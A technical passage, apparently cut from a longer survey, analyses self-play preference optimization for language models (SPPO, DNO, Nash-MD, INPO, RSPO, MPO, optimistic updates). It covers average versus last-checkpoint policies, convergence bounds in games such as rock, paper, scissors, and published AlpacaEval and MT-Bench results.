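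The other obstacles are inferred, since the papers do not give them as reasons. A developer would have to test several models for safety and quality instead of one. Users might notice the style changing between answers. Above all, a uniform mixture of SPPO's four policies would send a quarter of all prompts to the original model, the one the training was meant to improve. The theorem does not strictly require including that model. Each update depends only on the current policy, so the proof also works for an average that starts at a later round, with that round's policy as the new starting point.

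Merging the checkpoints into a single network is tempting, but the obvious ways of doing it give a different policy. Averaging the next-token probabilities with equal weights fails because the text written so far is evidence about which checkpoint is writing. The mixture's true next-token probabilities are

$$\bar\pi_T(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\pi_t(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}), \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_t(y_{<h} \mid x)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \pi_s(y_{<h} \mid x)},$$

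where $y_{<h}$ is the text before token $h$. With two checkpoints, if one gives the text so far a probability $e^5$ times higher than the other does, its weight is 99.3%, not 50%. A sampler that used these weights would reproduce the mixture exactly, but it would have to run every checkpoint at every token. Drawing one checkpoint at the start has the same result for a fraction of the cost.

Averaging the networks' weights generally gives a different policy from averaging their probabilities. In the simplest model, with one adjustable log-probability per response, averaging the weights means taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and renormalizing. Suppose one checkpoint gives three responses the probabilities 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. The mixture produces the third response 9% of the time, while the policy with averaged weights produces it 32%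 of the time, because it is the only response that has a very low probability under neither checkpoint. In a deep network the effect is harder to predict. The merged model may still be good, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

A developer could also sample responses from all the checkpoints and fine-tune a new model $\pi$ on them to imitate the mixture $\bar\pi_T$. The new model's win rate against any opponent would differ from the mixture's by at most the total variation distance between the two, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 nats per response would therefore lower the win rate by at most 0.1. Such a close match is difficult to achieve with long responses, but trying would take about as much compute as an ordinary round of supervised fine-tuning. None of these papers tests this approach.

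### A fixed opponent favours the best single checkpoint

The win rate is linear in the policy, so the mixture's expected win rate against any fixed opponent $\mu$ is just the average over its members:

$$P(\bar\pi_T \succ \mu) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \succ \mu) \;\le\; \max_t P(\pi_t \succ \mu).$$

The regret proof uses the same linearity to establish the average policy's guarantee. On a benchmark with a fixed opponent, this linearity also means that the mixture cannot beat its best member. The following table applies the formula to published raw win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the starting model included in the mixture.

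| Run and opponent | Start | Successive rounds | Uniform mixture | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral, against GPT-4 Turbo | 14.72 | 23.51, 27.62, 31.02 | 24.2 | 31.02 |
| SPPO, Llama, against GPT-4 Turbo | 22.57 | 31.74, 35.98, 39.85 | 32.5 | 39.85 |
| DNO, largest run, against GPT-4 Turbo | 6.99 | 10.67, 16.94, 26.74, 29.08, 34.98, 34.38 | 22.8 | 34.98 |
| DNO re-implementation, Llama, against GPT-4o | 35.51 | 43.04, 44.66, 48.26 | 42.9 | 48.26 |

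Excluding the starting model raises the SPPO Mistral mixture's score to 27.4%, which is still below the second round's. The formula does not apply exactly to the length-controlled score because that score comes from a regression that adjusts for length.

Using the mixture would have lowered a project's AlpacaEval score by between 5 and 12 points. If the project was judged by that score, this is probably reason enough to choose a late checkpoint, even if no one calculated the difference.

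The mixture's potential advantage is against an opponent that adapts to it. The best edge against the mixture is at most the average of the best edges against its members, because no opponent can do better against a member than that member's best reply does. The two are equal if one opponent is a best reply to every member. The mixture can still be easier to exploit than its strongest member. In the earlier rock, paper, scissors run, the average was easier to exploit than the latest policy in round 5 but much harder by round 25, when the best edge against it was 0.021.

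In this game, choosing the best of the 25 policies would not protect a developer as well as the average does. The KL divergence from equilibrium never falls below its starting value, and in rock, paper, scissors this implies that some opponent has an edge of at least 0.073 against each policy in the run.

Averaging helps only once the policies have moved far enough around the cycle for their weaknesses to offset each other. If three rounds of training mostly replace bad answers with better ones, including the early checkpoints makes the mixture weaker, even against an adaptive opponent.

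### Beating the previous round

Rosset and colleagues justify using a single DNO checkpoint by *monotonic improvement*. Each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor by at least $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$, so they expect the trained policy to improve every round if it approximates the update closely enough.

Beating the previous policy implies little about closeness to equilibrium, as rock, paper, scissors shows. For the first update of the same run, the bound guarantees that the new policy wins at least 50.5% of the time against the old one. It actually wins 51.0% of the time, but it is further from equilibrium in KL divergence. The improvements also do not add up. By round 20, after 19 updates that each beat their predecessor, the policy wins only about 45% of the time against the policy from round 1.

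Small training errors can also break the guarantee when steps are small. If the trained policy differs from the exact target by a total variation distance of 0.01, its win rate against the old policy can be one percentage point lower, which is the whole improvement in the example. Larger steps leave more room for error, but they also move the policy further around the cycle.

Tsai and colleagues add that the improvement is only over the previous iterate, under the preference function and prompts used in training. Benchmark scores may therefore not rise every round, and the student may not overtake a fixed teacher.

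Among the experiments in these papers, SPPO's PairRM comparison comes closest to testing the claim. Wu and colleagues compared the starting model and all the DPO, IPO and SPPO checkpoints with one another. Within each method, newer checkpoints beat older ones, so there was no sign of a cycle over three rounds. However, these win rates are averages over many prompts, and improvement on most of them could hide cycles on the rest. DPO and IPO also improved every round by this measure while their AlpacaEval scores stalled or fell, so a higher win rate against earlier checkpoints according to PairRM, the judge used in training, is weak evidence of general improvement.

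### Scores from round to round

The next table gives Wu and colleagues' results for Mistral. The last column is the average score on the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests, which cover science, common sense, school mathematics and similar tasks.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.11 | 14.72 | 7.51 | 65.74 |
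| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 7.21 | 66.67 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 7.49 | 66.75 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 7.59 | 66.40 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 7.02 | 65.62 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 7.06 | 65.38 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 7.09 | 64.52 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | – | 66.52 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | – | 64.66 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | – | 64.72 |

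Of the three methods, only SPPO's AlpacaEval scores rise every round. Its Arena-Hard score also rises each time, from 12.6 to 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3. DPO's drop of about two length-controlled points in the third round is close to the sampling error, but IPO's decline is larger and steadier. These results favour SPPO's loss for this model and judge. They don't show that SPPO is closer to equilibrium, because GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers are a single fixed opponent.

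On the other benchmarks, the last round is less clearly the best. SPPO's MT-Bench score fell below the starting model's for two rounds, and Wu and colleagues do not know why. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the third round's average is 0.35 points below the second's, mostly because the school mathematics score fell from 44.35 to 42.68. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability from training on preferences. The Llama model's average rose every round, from 68.37 to 69.35, 69.91 and 70.29, although its mathematics score also fell slightly each time. When *S-SPPO* re-tested the Llama checkpoints on Arena-Hard, the last one scored slightly lower than the first.

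In DNO's largest run, the best checkpoint depends on the measure:

| Round | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.76 | 6.99 | 6.88 |
| 1 | 8.96 | 10.67 | 6.53 |
| 2 | 14.61 | 16.94 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 21.81 | 26.74 | 7.21 |
| 4 | 22.93 | 29.08 | 7.24 |
| 5 | 32.06 | 34.98 | 6.75 |
| 6 | 33.05 | 34.38 | 6.97 |

Round 6 has the highest length-controlled score, round 5 the highest raw score and round 2 the highest MT-Bench score. The difference between the last two rounds is within sampling error on all three measures. Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts as MT-Bench. That is reasonable, but both benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as the judge, and GPT-4 Turbo also rated the training data.

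In the smaller three-round run, the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 65.2 to 66.8, 67.1 and 67.5. But the school mathematics score fell from 63.5 to 57.2, 56.2 and 54.2, so a developer who cared about mathematics would have kept the starting model.

Rosset and colleagues mention a practical reason to keep earlier checkpoints even if nobody deploys them. Each round trains on outputs from the previous one, so a fault in the ratings carries forward, and the only way to fix it is to return to the round that introduced it.

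The re-implementation of DNO by Tsai and colleagues shows how much the pattern can depend on the rater. These are length-controlled win rates (%) against GPT-4o:

| Model and rater | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GPT-4o | 31.71 | 39.01 | 41.57 | 45.32 |
| Llama 8B, Llama 70B | 31.71 | 37.35 | 40.01 | 40.13 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 6.77 | 9.94 | 13.62 | 18.44 |
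| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | 6.77 | 16.40 | 14.29 | 16.30 |

With Mistral Large as the rater, the Mistral model peaked in the first round, but only 0.1 points above the third, and its raw score was slightly higher in the third. The run was therefore closer to flat than declining. The model's average answer length went from 8,264 characters to 5,365 and then 7,699. Mistral Large also formatted its ratings less consistently than GPT-4o, but Tsai and colleagues did not count the formatting failures or blame them for the result.

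Changing the opponent can also change which checkpoint is best. When GPT-4o rated the Mistral model's training data, the third-round checkpoint was clearly best against GPT-4o. Against the older GPT-4-0613, the same model's raw win rate fell from 40.17% in the second round to 37.85% in the third. The drop could be noise from a single run. If it is real, a model can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, which testing against a single fixed opponent would not show.

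Using the same benchmark to choose the best round and to report its score also inflates that score. If three checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.7 points, the best of the three would look 1.4 points better than it was, on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the checkpoints answer the same prompts. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their choice of learning rate, which they made after the first round of each experiment.

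### Opponents that adapt

None of these language-model experiments trains a new opponent to beat a finished checkpoint. AlpacaEval uses reference answers that another model wrote in advance, and the PairRM comparison uses existing checkpoints. In SPO's game with three options, where the equilibrium is known, Swamy and colleagues checked the average choice but not the final policy.

A direct test would be to freeze a checkpoint and train a challenger whose reward is its win rate against that checkpoint. If the challenger won a fraction $w$ of comparisons on new prompts, the checkpoint's duality gap on those prompts would be at least $2w - 1$. Repeating the test against the mixture of checkpoints would show whether averaging had made the model harder to beat. A second judge would need to check the result, because a challenger trained with PairRM could win simply by writing longer answers.

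A challenger can also be built without training, by sampling 16 responses from the checkpoint and submitting the one that the judge ranks highest. Wu and colleagues built such a system with PairRM, which raised the third SPPO model's length-controlled win rate from 28.53% to 32.13%, but they tested it only against GPT-4 Turbo. It could do much better against a single response from the same checkpoint, winning 16 times out of 17 (94%) if the judge ranked all responses in a strict order and never erred. A win rate near 94% would mean that the checkpoint was far from equilibrium, even with no cycle in the preferences, because its answers still varied widely in quality. More training might fix that, but averaging the checkpoint with earlier ones would not.

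## Updates designed so that the last policy converges

The exponential-weights update responds to the policy the opponent just used. In self-play, the opponent is a copy that moves at the same time, so every correction comes one round late. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with $\eta = 1$, this delay increases the KL divergence from equilibrium by 8.3% per round. One remedy is to pull the policy back towards a fixed reference every round. Another is to base the update on a forecast of the opponent's next policy.

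### A pull towards a reference policy

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues change the game as well as the update. Each player pays a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

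This *regularized game* has exactly one equilibrium, $\pi_\tau$, which satisfies

$$\pi_\tau(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_\tau)/\tau\big).$$

It generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game. Take the policy from the earlier run, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as the reference, and let $\tau = 0.1$. The regularized equilibrium is then (0.326, 0.386, 0.288), and an opponent who always plays scissors beats it 53% of the time. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi_\tau$ and averaging over an opponent's responses gives a general limit on this bias:

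$$P(\pi \succ \pi_\tau) - \frac{1}{2} \le \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

An opponent that always gives the same response, which has reference probability $e^{-50}$, can have an edge of at most $50\tau$, so guaranteeing an edge of at most 0.05 requires $\tau \le 0.001$.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), first mixes the current policy with the reference and then applies the exponential-weights update to the mixture. Tang and colleagues restate it as

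$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})\big).$$

This is a *geometric mixture*, a weighted average of log-probabilities. It differs from the average policy of the earlier theorem, which averages the probabilities themselves.

The mixing step damps the rotation. With a uniform reference, $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the KL divergence from the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors falls by about 12% per round once the policy is close. The general argument is the regret proof with $\pi_\tau$ as the comparator. Mixing shrinks the distance by a factor of $1 - \eta\tau$, Hoeffding's lemma limits the overshoot to $\eta^2/8$, and the remaining terms add up to at most zero because no policy beats $\pi_\tau$ in the regularized game. Hence

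$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_t) + \frac{\eta^2}{8}.$$

Munos and colleagues prove a last-iterate bound of this form; the constant here comes from redoing the calculation with Hoeffding's lemma. With a fixed step size, the bound falls geometrically to a floor of $\eta/(8\tau)$. If the steps shrink like $2/(\tau t)$, the floor disappears and the distance after $T$ rounds is at most about $1/(2\tau^2 T)$. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* describes Nash-MD's convergence as linear, meaning geometric. With a fixed step size, convergence can be linear only down to an error that depends on the step size, because $\pi_\tau$ is not exactly a fixed point of the update. The update uses win rates against the mixture, while the formula for $\pi_\tau$ uses win rates against $\pi_\tau$ itself.

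The bound $1/(2\tau^2 T)$ shrinks faster with $T$ than $1/\sqrt{T}$ does, but it grows quickly as $\tau$ shrinks. For the earlier opponent that is 50 nats away, $\tau = 0.001$ gives a bias of at most 0.05. Keeping the error from unfinished convergence below another 0.05 requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005, which the bound guarantees after about 100 million rounds. The average policy of the plain update needs 2,500 rounds for the same total edge of 0.10.

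INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization), which Yuheng Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts from the same geometric mixture but measures win rates against $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

Now $\pi_\tau$ is an exact resting point. Tang and colleagues list INPO among the methods whose last policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game. Repeating the calculation for this update, with training starting at the reference, gives the same inequality with $\eta^2/2$ in place of $\eta^2/8$, so the rate is again of order $1/(\tau^2 T)$. When $\tau$ is small, the damping works in rock, paper, scissors only if the step size is below about $24\tau$. A smaller $\tau$ therefore requires smaller steps as well as more of them.

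Both updates depend on the algebra of one particular penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as the *reverse* KL divergence. Tang and colleagues designed RSPO (regularized self-play policy optimization) to allow others. It adds a penalty $\lambda R(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ directly to the SPPO loss, where $R$ can be the reverse KL divergence, the *forward* KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ or another measure of distance. Their theorem says that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty. It assumes that $R$ is sufficiently convex, that $\eta \le \tau$ and that the responses always come from the policy being trained. (In the printed update, the penalty has weight $\tau$ where the derivation needs $\eta\tau$. Taken literally, the update would converge to the equilibrium for a penalty weight of $\tau/\eta$.)

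### Moving the reference

Updating the reference removes the bias. Two methods from 2024, Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Mingzhi Wang and colleagues, and COMAL, by Yixin Liu and colleagues, do this by solving a regularized game, making its solution the new reference and repeating. MPO calls the reference a magnet.

Write $\pi_k$ for the reference in outer round $k$. The solution of that round's game satisfies

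$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_{k+1})/\tau\big).$$

This is the exponential-weights update with $\eta = 1/\tau$ and one change: the win rate is against the new policy instead of the old one. The change removes the delay. For any equilibrium $\pi^*$ of the original game, the same algebra that showed the plain update drifting outward now gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

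Each outer round moves the policy closer to an equilibrium until the policy stops changing. If the initial policy gives every response positive probability, it can stop only at an equilibrium. The inequality holds even if the equilibrium lacks full support or is not unique. In rock, paper, scissors with $\tau = 0.1$, starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the best opponent's edge falls from 0.150 to 0.030, 0.015 and then 0.004 over three outer rounds.

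However, the new policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it can't be computed in one step. Each outer round has to run an inner algorithm, such as Nash-MD or INPO, long enough to solve that round's game accurately. A smaller $\tau$ reduces the number of outer rounds but makes each game harder to solve.

SPPO and DNO resemble this scheme because they too measure the log-ratio from the latest policy and reset it every round. The important difference is that SPPO and DNO evaluate everything against opponent responses collected at the start of a round, while the scheme needs win rates against the policy as it changes within the round.

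Moving the reference also removes the protection a fixed one provides against over-optimizing the judge, because the model can then drift as far from the original as it does under SPPO.

### Forecasting the opponent's next policy

*Optimistic multiplicative weights*, the Optimistic Hedge rule of an earlier section, approximates the missing win rate by extrapolation. It assumes that the next change in each response's win rate will equal the last one:

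$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,\exp\Big(\eta\big[2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

In the earlier run of rock, paper, scissors, the KL divergence from equilibrium starts at 0.070. The first update raises it to 0.075 under both rules, because the optimistic rule has no previous round to extrapolate from. The second update raises it to 0.081 under the plain rule and lowers it to 0.072 under the optimistic one. Close to equilibrium, the optimistic rule reduces the divergence by about 9% per round. For small steps, each round multiplies the divergence by about $1 - \eta^2/12$ under the optimistic rule, compared with $1 + \eta^2/12$ under the plain rule.

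An *extragradient* method replaces the extrapolation with a trial step. It applies the plain update once, measures win rates against the resulting policy, then goes back to $\pi_t$ and updates it with those win rates. The method requires two sets of win rates per round and reduces the divergence by about 8% at $\eta = 1$. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* combines the extragradient update with a penalty for distance from the reference.

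In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Shulun Chen and colleagues prove the strongest of these results for the original preference game. If some equilibrium has full support and $\eta < 1$, the latest policy of the optimistic update converges to an equilibrium. After an initial burn-in period, its KL divergence from that equilibrium falls geometrically. If there are many equilibria, the limit is the one closest in KL divergence to the starting policy. An earlier theorem by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues (2020) required a unique equilibrium.

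The constants depend on $\varepsilon$, the smallest probability that the limiting equilibrium gives to any response. The bound on the burn-in contains $|A|^2/\varepsilon^6$, where $|A|$ is the number of responses, and the rate of decrease afterwards contains $\varepsilon^3$. For rock, paper, scissors, $|A|^2/\varepsilon^6$ is 6,561. For $10^{450}$ responses it is at least $10^{3600}$. Shulun Chen and colleagues say that neither bound is tight. The full-support assumption is a more basic problem, because it fails if the possible responses include gibberish or if one response beats all the others. The theorem could still describe a smaller game between a few good answers, if training had already eliminated the rest.

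Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the optimistic update is slow when the win rates have low variance under the current policy. Under the plain update, the KL divergence from a full-support equilibrium grows each round by about $\eta^2/2$ times this variance. They prove that under the optimistic update the divergence falls each round by between $\eta^2/20$ and $5\eta^2/4$ times the variance, provided the step is small and the equilibrium is unique and has full support.

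The variance is small whenever the policy nearly always gives the same response. A policy that plays rock 98% of the time, and paper and scissors 1% each, loses to paper 98.5% of the time. But the variance of its win rates is only 0.005, because it rarely plays paper or scissors, the two responses whose win rates differ from rock's. Progress is therefore slowest near the boundary, and the policy spends many rounds there if the equilibrium is nearby.

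Their bound on the rate includes a factor that is exponentially small in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest equilibrium probability. They show that such a factor is unavoidable, because for any number of rounds $T$ there is a game with two actions per player in which the KL divergence falls no faster than $\exp(-40\eta^2 e^{-1/\delta}\, t)$ up to round $T$.

The lower bound is consistent with the polynomial dependence on $\varepsilon$ in the other theorem. It fixes the number of rounds $T$ before the game is chosen, while the polynomial rate applies only after the burn-in, which may be longer than $T$. The hard games are also not preference games themselves. In a preference game with two responses and a full-support equilibrium, the responses must tie.

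The permitted step sizes also differ greatly. For rock, paper, scissors, the condition of Lazarsfeld and colleagues is $\eta \le 0.0045$. Near equilibrium, reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100 takes about 2.7 million rounds at $\eta = 0.0045$, compared with 48 at $\eta = 1$.

### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues turn any average-policy guarantee into a last-iterate guarantee without a new convergence proof. Their reduction runs an ordinary learning algorithm internally, but the player uses the running average $\bar\pi_t$ of that algorithm's policies in the game, so the latest policy played is the average.

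The difficulty is that the internal algorithm needs win rates against $\pi_t$, and nobody plays $\pi_t$. Linearity solves this. If every player uses its running average, each one can recover the missing win rates from two consecutive observations:

$$P(y \succ \pi_t) = t\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t) - (t-1)\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_{t-1}).$$

The internal algorithm receives the same numbers it would have received in ordinary play, so it produces the same policies. If that algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights with step size 1/2, then after $T$ rounds of a two-player game with equal action sets, no player can gain more than $4\log|A|/T$ by deviating. With $10^{450}$ possible responses, 83,000 rounds are enough to bring this bound down to 0.05.

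This requires the exact win rate of every response, which Cai and colleagues call gradient feedback. If each player sees only the result of the response it sampled, it must estimate all the win rates before it can apply the formula. Their version for this case repeats each policy for a number of rounds proportional to $|A|t^4$ and mixes in random exploration. Its error bound shrinks like $(|A|/T)^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is too slow to be useful when each action is a whole response.

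The reduction is useful for independent players who care about what they do in each round. A developer running self-play controls both sides and could compute the average at the end. Cai and colleagues similarly require a guarantee that holds at every round, because one that holds only for a preset final round $T$ could be met by running any no-regret algorithm for $T - 1$ rounds and outputting the average in round $T$. With neural networks, the running average is still a mixture of all past checkpoints, so the reduction doesn't remove the need to serve or distill it.

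The next table compares the guarantees for exact updates. The rates for MPO and EGPO are from Shulun Chen and colleagues' comparison of algorithms.

| Method | Policy that converges | Equilibrium | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Latest | Regularized game | KL of order $1/(\tau^2 T)$ | Shrinking steps |
| INPO | Latest | Regularized game | KL of order $1/(\tau^2 T)$ | Shrinking steps |
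| RSPO | Latest | Game with the chosen penalty | None stated | Convex penalty, $\eta \le \tau$, fresh samples |
| MPO | Latest | Original game | Gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms | Accurate solution of each regularized game |
| COMAL | Latest | Original game | Convergence in the limit | Accurate solution of each regularized game |
| EGPO | Latest | Original game, up to an error set by the penalty | Gap of order $1/T$, up to logarithms | Penalty matched to the desired accuracy |
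| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Latest | Original game | Geometric after the burn-in | Full-support equilibrium, $\eta < 1$ |
| Reduction of Cai and colleagues | Running average | Original game | Gap of order $\log\lvert A\rvert/T$ | Win rate of every response |

### From exact updates to training losses

Like SPPO and DNO, the language-model versions of these methods replace exact updates with sampled pairs and gradient steps.

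INPO's loss is the most faithful to the exact update. INPO samples two responses from the current policy, has the judge pick a winner, and fits the difference between their log-ratios to a constant. The log-ratios are relative to the geometric mixture of the latest policy and the reference, and the constant is $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is defined as the multiplier on the win rate. Every pair gets the same target, however much better the winner is. This works because a response with a high win rate wins more often, so the average push on it is proportional to its win rate. Expanding the square shows that the expected loss differs from the exact regression loss only by a constant. INPO does not need to estimate win rates or a normalizing constant.

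Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, prove the same equivalence for a related loss and stress that both responses must come directly from the current policy. (Their constant, $1/(2\eta)$, fits a convention in which $\eta$ divides the win rate, but their update multiplies the win rate by $\eta$.) The equivalence fails if training keeps only the best and worst of several samples, as SPPO does. It also applies only to the minimizer of the expected loss, and a few hundred gradient steps on one batch may stop far from that minimizer.

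Drawing a whole response from Nash-MD's geometric mixture is difficult because it requires a normalizing constant over all responses. Munos and colleagues instead mix the next-token log-probabilities and renormalize at every token, which gives a different distribution from the original mixture.

The settings of RSPO's experiments conflict with the conditions of its theorem. Tang and colleagues present the penalty as an addition that leaves SPPO's other hyperparameters unchanged. Their best Mistral run uses penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.5, so if $\eta$ is still 1000, the condition $\eta \le \tau$ fails by a factor of at least 2,000. That run also uses the forward KL divergence, which violates the convexity assumption, as they acknowledge when they discuss its effect on win rates. They describe training as effectively on-policy because each round has a single optimizer update on its batch, but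 SPPO's published settings, which they say they follow, amount to about 310 updates per round.

The number of rounds is a problem for all the regularized methods. After three exact Nash-MD updates with the best step sizes, the bound on the KL divergence from $\pi_\tau$ is about $1/(13\tau^2)$. For this bound to guarantee that stopping there adds at most 0.05 to any opponent's win rate, $\tau$ must be at least 3.9. With a penalty that strong, the ratio between two responses' probabilities at equilibrium can differ from the same ratio under the reference model by at most 29%. The bound therefore guarantees that three rounds are enough only when the target is nearly the same as the starting model.

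### Scores against SPPO and iterative DPO

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, keeping SPPO's Mistral model, prompts, judge and sampling. The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0. The last column gives self-BLEU after round 3, which measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more varied answers.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU |
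|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 | – |
| SPPO | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 | 0.758 |
| RSPO, $\chi^2$ penalty | 26.70 | 28.78 | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| RSPO, reverse KL | 25.52 | 32.26 | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| RSPO, forward and reverse KL | 23.16 | 27.91 | 35.44 | 0.714 |

The two best variants beat SPPO by six to seven points, well beyond sampling error. Tang and colleagues also trained SPPO for nine rounds to check whether it just needed more training. Its best checkpoint was the third, at 29.17%, and later ones scored lower. The advantage was smaller on other models. For Gemma-2B, the score rose from 50.54% to 51.83%, which is within sampling error.

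Some of the advantage probably comes from tuning. Tang and colleagues searched over penalties and their weights and chose the combination for Mistral to balance answer length against win rate, which the length-controlled score rewards, while SPPO used its default settings.

The scores are also weak evidence about whether the last policy converges. The best variant gained 7.5 points in its final round, so its policy was still changing quickly when training stopped. Tang and colleagues attribute SPPO's later decline to over-optimization of PairRM, which could also explain why the penalty helps, even if the policy never cycles. A cycling policy should eventually lose to its own earlier checkpoints according to PairRM, while a policy that exploits PairRM should keep beating them. Comparing the nine SPPO checkpoints with each other could help to separate the two explanations.

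Wu, Huang and colleagues compared SPPO, INPO and DPO with their own method, MNPO, in which a policy competes against several opponents. They trained Google's instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
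| SPPO | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past policies as opponents | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

INPO and SPPO score nearly the same on AlpacaEval, while INPO leads by four points on Arena-Hard. This fits the idea that keeping the policy close to the reference helps, but each figure is a single score and the methods differ in other ways. MNPO's training preferences came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each response. Preferences derived from such scores are always transitive, so the experiment cannot test how well a method handles intransitive ones.

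Wu, Huang and colleagues state that MNPO's average policy converges at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ when all players share one judge, but they give no guarantee for the last policy. If the players share a judge and start from the same policy, the update reduces to ordinary exponential weights. The paper states no equilibrium guarantee when each player has a different judge.

The trained version measures log-ratios from a weighted mixture of past policies, which is intended to stabilize training. In rock, paper, scissors, starting each update from the geometric average of the last two policies slows the outward spiral. For small steps, the KL divergence still grows, but about seven times more slowly per round. Using old policies makes the steps smoother but doesn't provide the forecast or the fixed pull that would reverse the drift.

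### Distance to equilibrium in small games

Shulun Chen and colleagues measured convergence directly by building random preference games in which they could compute the duality gap exactly. The policy had a separate parameter for each of 10 responses in one set of games, and was a neural network with 100 responses in the other. They compared optimistic multiplicative weights with SPPO, MPO, EGPO and two other algorithms, using a penalty weight of 0.001 for the regularized methods.

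The duality gap of the optimistic update fell geometrically in every game with 10 responses. The regularized methods that converged levelled off at a gap that depended on the penalty, as the bias formula predicts. With a neural network, the optimistic update still did better than the alternatives. Even in games of this size, the latest policy and the average policy of regularized mirror descent behaved very differently.

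SPPO and MPO did not converge despite an extensive search over hyperparameters. Both methods have to solve an optimization problem in every round, and the convergence argument for a moving reference assumes that this problem is solved accurately. The experiment allowed ten gradient steps for each problem, which Shulun Chen and colleagues suspect was too few. More steps would have further slowed the two methods, which already took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the single-step ones.

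The optimistic update had advantages here that it would not have with a language model. Its loss averaged over pairs drawn uniformly from all the responses, with exact win rates, and the optimizer's step size was proportional to the number of responses. Uniformly drawn text would be gibberish, so a practical version would have to sample responses from the model. It would also have to estimate win rates from a few comparisons, and the extrapolation amplifies the noise in those estimates. If the errors in two consecutive rounds are independent and have equal variance, $2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})$ has five times the variance of a single estimate. Shulun Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to try the method on a large language model.
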